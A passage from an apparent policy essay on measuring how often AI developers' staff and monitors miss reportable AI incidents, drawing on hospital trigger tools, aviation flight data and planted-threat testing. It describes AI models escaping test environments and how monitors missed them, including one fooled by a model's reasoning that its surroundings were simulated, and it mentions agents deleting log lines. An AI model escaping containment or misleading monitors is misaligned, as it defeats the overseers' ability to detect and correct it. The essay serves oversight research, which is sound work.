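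The scan found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it finds most events. A scan that caught only half of all break-ins would have about a 6% chance of catching all four, but one that caught 70% would have a 24% chance. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the scan, which probably made them easier to find than incidents it didn't know about.

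The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that reporting duties begin when a company knows about an event, and treats the scan as a measure of the resources needed to find out. But a far smaller search had already found three of the incidents in about a day, and the fourth had also turned up before the scan. The scan provided some assurance that there were no more. Finding an event can therefore take far fewer resources than showing that none remain, and a regulator could reasonably expect the smaller search even from a small developer.

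### What monitors and reviewers miss

Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts of its break-ins. One of them, a language model that reviews transcripts after the event, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated the actions as permitted on that basis. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

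Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would create a different gap. The same monitor would have caught the break-in by Anthropic's internal research model, but probably only because that model noticed the harm it had caused and described it. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and escalate an event if either version flags it, though this would produce more false alarms.

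Anthropic also tried the classifier that blocks risky actions in Claude Code's automatic mode. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests the research model's case looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier's instructions allow. OpenAI's responders may have made a similar mistake in June. Anthropic doesn't use this classifier in hacking tests, because it would flag too much of the activity the tests are meant to involve.

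Anthropic has since built a monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company reports that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in the break-ins, but it built the monitor in response to those incidents. The monitor's performance on a new kind of escape is unknown.

Even when a monitor correctly flags a problem, reviewers can dismiss the flag. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed valid flags on flawed training environments as false positives, and Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. To measure how often this happens, a company could have a second reviewer read a random sample of dismissed flags without knowing the first decision. If staff dismissed 2,000 flags in a month and five of 100 sampled flags proved valid, they probably dismissed about 100 valid flags that month.

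### Flight recorders and pilots' reports

Airlines have long combined machine records with reports from staff. Many download data from routine flights and use software to find events in which an aircraft exceeded a set limit, such as hard landings or overly fast approaches. The recorder captures these events whether or not the pilots thought they were unusual.

Pilots, like NASA's engineers, can get used to deviations. The Flight Safety Foundation's work on abandoned landings found that about 3% to 4% of approaches were unstable, meaning the aircraft was outside the limits for measures such as speed or rate of descent. Crews landed anyway in about 97% of those cases, although airlines' rules generally required them to climb away and try again. An airline that relied on crews to report approaches they considered abnormal would probably hear about few of the unstable ones.

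Airlines still need pilots' reports because flight data rarely show why something happened. A pilot can report that a controller's instruction was confusing, that the crew was tired, or that another aircraft came too close without affecting any readings on the pilot's own aircraft.

Unlike flight data, an AI transcript includes the model's stated reasons, though the Mythos 5 case shows that these can mislead. The transcript does not record what an engineer thought before closing an alert. Setting limits for the software is also harder for a developer than for an airline, because an airline can define a hard landing by the force of the impact, while nobody has a comparable measure of deception.

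### Checking records against staff reports

A company can find out what staff miss by checking its records against their reports, as HHS OIG did in hospitals. Hospitals do this themselves with trigger tools. Reviewers search a patient's chart for clues, such as a drug that reverses an opioid overdose, and then read further to see whether medical care harmed the patient.

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (Classen et al., 2011) compared three methods on the records of 795 patients at three American hospitals. Together, the methods found 393 harmful events.

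| Method | Events found | Share of the 393 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger tool | 354 | 90% |
| Software that searches hospitals' billing codes | 35 | 9% |
| Voluntary staff reports | 4 | 1% |

The 1% is far below the 14% that HHS OIG found among Medicare patients, perhaps because the studies covered different hospitals and counted reports differently. Neither figure is a good guide to the rate at another organisation. AI developers also have reason to be wary of relying on automated detection, because the software was fully automatic and still missed about nine in ten events.

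An AI company could search its transcripts for the triggers it gives engineers, such as a model using a password that is not on its run sheet. Specialists would confirm which events were reportable, and someone would then check whether each had a matching ticket or escalation.

The reviewers also need to read some transcripts that the software did not flag. At AISI, the first alert led staff to one run with malicious activity, but a review of all 122 runs found unsanctioned actions in ten. A frontier developer has too many runs to review them all, so it would have to sample them.

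Suppose software flags 1,000 out of 100,000 runs, and reviewers find 30 reportable events among them. They then read a random 1,000 of the other 99,000 runs and find one more. That event represents about 99 in the unflagged runs, so the estimated total is 129, of which the software caught fewer than a quarter. If the reviewers had found none in the sample, there could still be almost 300 events in the unflagged runs, because the usual 95% upper limit after finding none in 1,000 runs is about three per 1,000.

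### Estimating what both sources miss

When staff reports and log reviews each miss some events, a company can use the overlap between them to estimate the total. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and checking how many marked animals appear in a second catch.

Suppose staff report 40 reportable events in a year. A separate log review finds 60, including 12 that staff had reported. Staff therefore reported 12 of the 60 events in the review, or 20%. If they were equally likely to report the events that the review missed, their 40 reports are 20% of the total:

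total ≈ (40 × 60) / 12 = 200

The two sources together contain 88 different events (40 + 60 − 12), so about 112 are in neither. Because only 12 events are in both, sampling error could put the reporting rate anywhere from roughly 12% to 32%.

The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that an event is equally likely to appear in the log review whether or not staff reported it. This assumption is unlikely to hold, because people and software can both easily notice a crashed server and may both miss a slightly altered log. In the invented example below, 440 events produce the same counts as before.

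| Kind of event | True number | Staff report | Log review finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Subtle | 400 | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| Total | 440 | 40 | 60 | 12 |

The company would still estimate 200 events and a reporting rate of 20%, but the real rate would be 40 out of 440, or about 9%. When both sources catch the same obvious events, the overlap is too large, so the method underestimates the total and overestimates how often staff report events.

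Estimating each kind of event separately gives the correct totals here of 40 obvious events (20 × 20 / 10) and 400 subtle ones (20 × 40 / 2). But the estimate for subtle events depends on an overlap of just two events. With an overlap of three, it would have been 267.

The estimated total can also be too high if engineers stop reporting events that they expect a monitor to catch, because fewer events then appear in both sources. With an overlap of six, the estimate would be 400 events and a reporting rate of 10%, even if the true total were 200. Reviewers therefore need to search the logs without using staff reports, and staff should report events even when a monitor has already flagged them. The reviewers must also apply the same definition to both sources, or some of the 60 events may not belong in the calculation.

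METR and Redwood Research did a related check during their investigation at OpenAI. They took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good way to test whether a set of transcripts is complete, but OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for references to that same board, so the check could not show how much the agents communicated elsewhere.

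### Planted events

A company doesn't have to estimate the number of events if it creates them itself. Airports do this with a system called threat image projection, which occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener decides whether to stop the bag, a message reveals that the threat was fictional. The airport can then calculate the share of inserted threats that screeners missed.

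A high score on these images does not mean the whole checkpoint works. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried banned items past American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. They had to get real objects past body scanners, searches and X-ray machines, so the result covers many more steps than spotting a picture.

Companies already send employees fake phishing emails, which imitate attempts to steal passwords, and measure how many employees report them. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* put the share at about 20%. OpenAI is adding automated tests of whether its security controls work. To test the people as well, an AI company could plant an alert about a fictional agent using someone else's password, with a matching transcript and network logs. It could then record whether an engineer opened the alert, asked what the agent was doing and escalated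 it.

A few people outside the on-call team would need to know about the exercise so they could stop it before anyone shut down a real service or contacted a regulator. Everyone else should treat the event as real until they have decided what to do. Otherwise, engineers may learn to assume that strange alerts are drills, which would make the company less safe than before the test.

The company also has to choose how many events to plant. If engineers escalate six out of 20, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. With 30 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 22% to 40%. But people find targets more easily when they see them often, so planting 100 events could raise the escalation rate the test is meant to measure.

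### Written scenarios

Scenarios take fewer resources than faked events and can cover events too dangerous or complicated to fake. A typical one might read: "During a hacking test, an agent deleted two lines from its log. The team discarded the score. Nobody was harmed." Engineers would first describe the event in their own words and say what they would do next. The question of whether any trigger applied would come after that, because asking it earlier would give away the answer.

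The set should include ordinary events, since an engineer who escalates everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Testers can then score the answers with signal detection theory, as in the experiments on rare targets. Sensitivity is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of reportable events escalated, *F* is the share of ordinary events escalated, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve.

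| Engineer | Reportable events escalated | Ordinary events escalated | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 1.7 |
| B | 50% | 2% | 2.1 |

Engineer B misses more reportable events but is better at telling them apart from ordinary ones. B mainly needs encouragement to escalate doubtful cases, while A would benefit more from training on which events matter.

Changing one detail at a time can show why engineers fail to escalate an event. Half of them could read that the agent deleted the lines during a test, and the other half that it did so while helping a customer. If the second group escalates the event much more often, the engineers are probably making an exception for tests that isn't in the triggers.

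As the legal surveys suggested, scenario scores are best treated as an upper limit, and they are more useful alongside the other measures. If staff escalate 80% of reportable events in scenarios, 40% of planted events and 20% of real ones, the first drop suggests that they know the rules but fail to notice events or apply the rules on shift. The second could mean that real events are harder to recognise, or that staff are afraid to report something with real consequences.

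### Who should run the tests

The developer can run these tests most easily because it controls the alerts, logs and forms. It also has a reason to plant easy events and choose favourable samples. An outside evaluator could instead choose the planted events and the samples, and decide which events count as reportable, while the developer's staff ran the tests on their own systems. Only a regulator could require every developer to use the same method.

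METR's work in 2026 shows that companies will give outsiders much of the access such tests need, at least when they choose to.

| Work by METR | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, July–August | Six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 transcripts, discussions with nine researchers | OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information |
| Anthropic's break-ins, agreed by September | Wide access to transcripts, and to employees who may share confidential information | An initial term of eight weeks |
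| Anthropic's risk report, October | The report itself | Anthropic could veto publication |
| AI's effect on the pace of research at Anthropic, November | Internal evidence | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Reviews described as independent differed in the quality of their access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on what Anthropic had written, although the company made no redactions. At OpenAI, the investigators at first had only about 285 transcripts, which the company had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted the gaps, and OpenAI later supplied a much fuller set. An evaluator who accepts the first sample may miss what the company's search missed.

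Redactions should cause less trouble in a study of staff reporting than they did in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it removed information from that report that could help competitors move faster. A finding that staff reported, for example, 12 of 60 events would help competitors little. METR was also allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and researchers who study reporting should have the same right.

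Longer arrangements have since begun. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

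NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same criticism but welcomes the choice of evaluators. The terms quoted there let METR look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR will also receive samples of the monitoring records, so it could compare its findings with OpenAI's flags and estimate how much the monitors miss.

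According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data. That access suits a study of why a model misbehaved, but estimating what people miss would also require tickets and on-call messages, which show how engineers responded.

Interviews may also be hard to use. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined. If an engineer told an evaluator that an alert had looked like "just another test", OpenAI could keep that explanation out of the report unless a ticket or message confirmed it.

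### Does searching create liability?

A company's lawyers might object to a log review because it could uncover events that nobody had recognised as reportable. The review could start a 72-hour deadline in Illinois, and it would leave a written list of the events staff had missed. Tests that use planted events or scenarios carry much less risk because no reportable event has taken place. A poor score on these tests could still hurt the company later if a court asked whether it knew its engineers were missing incidents.

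American aviation rules partly address this problem. Once the regulator has approved an airline's flight-data programme, it generally does not use the data to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. A legislature could similarly protect AI developers from penalties for late reporting when an approved review uncovers an old event and the company reports it promptly. The protection should not cover events that staff had already escalated, because a company could then withhold a report it knew was due and later claim to have found the event in a review.
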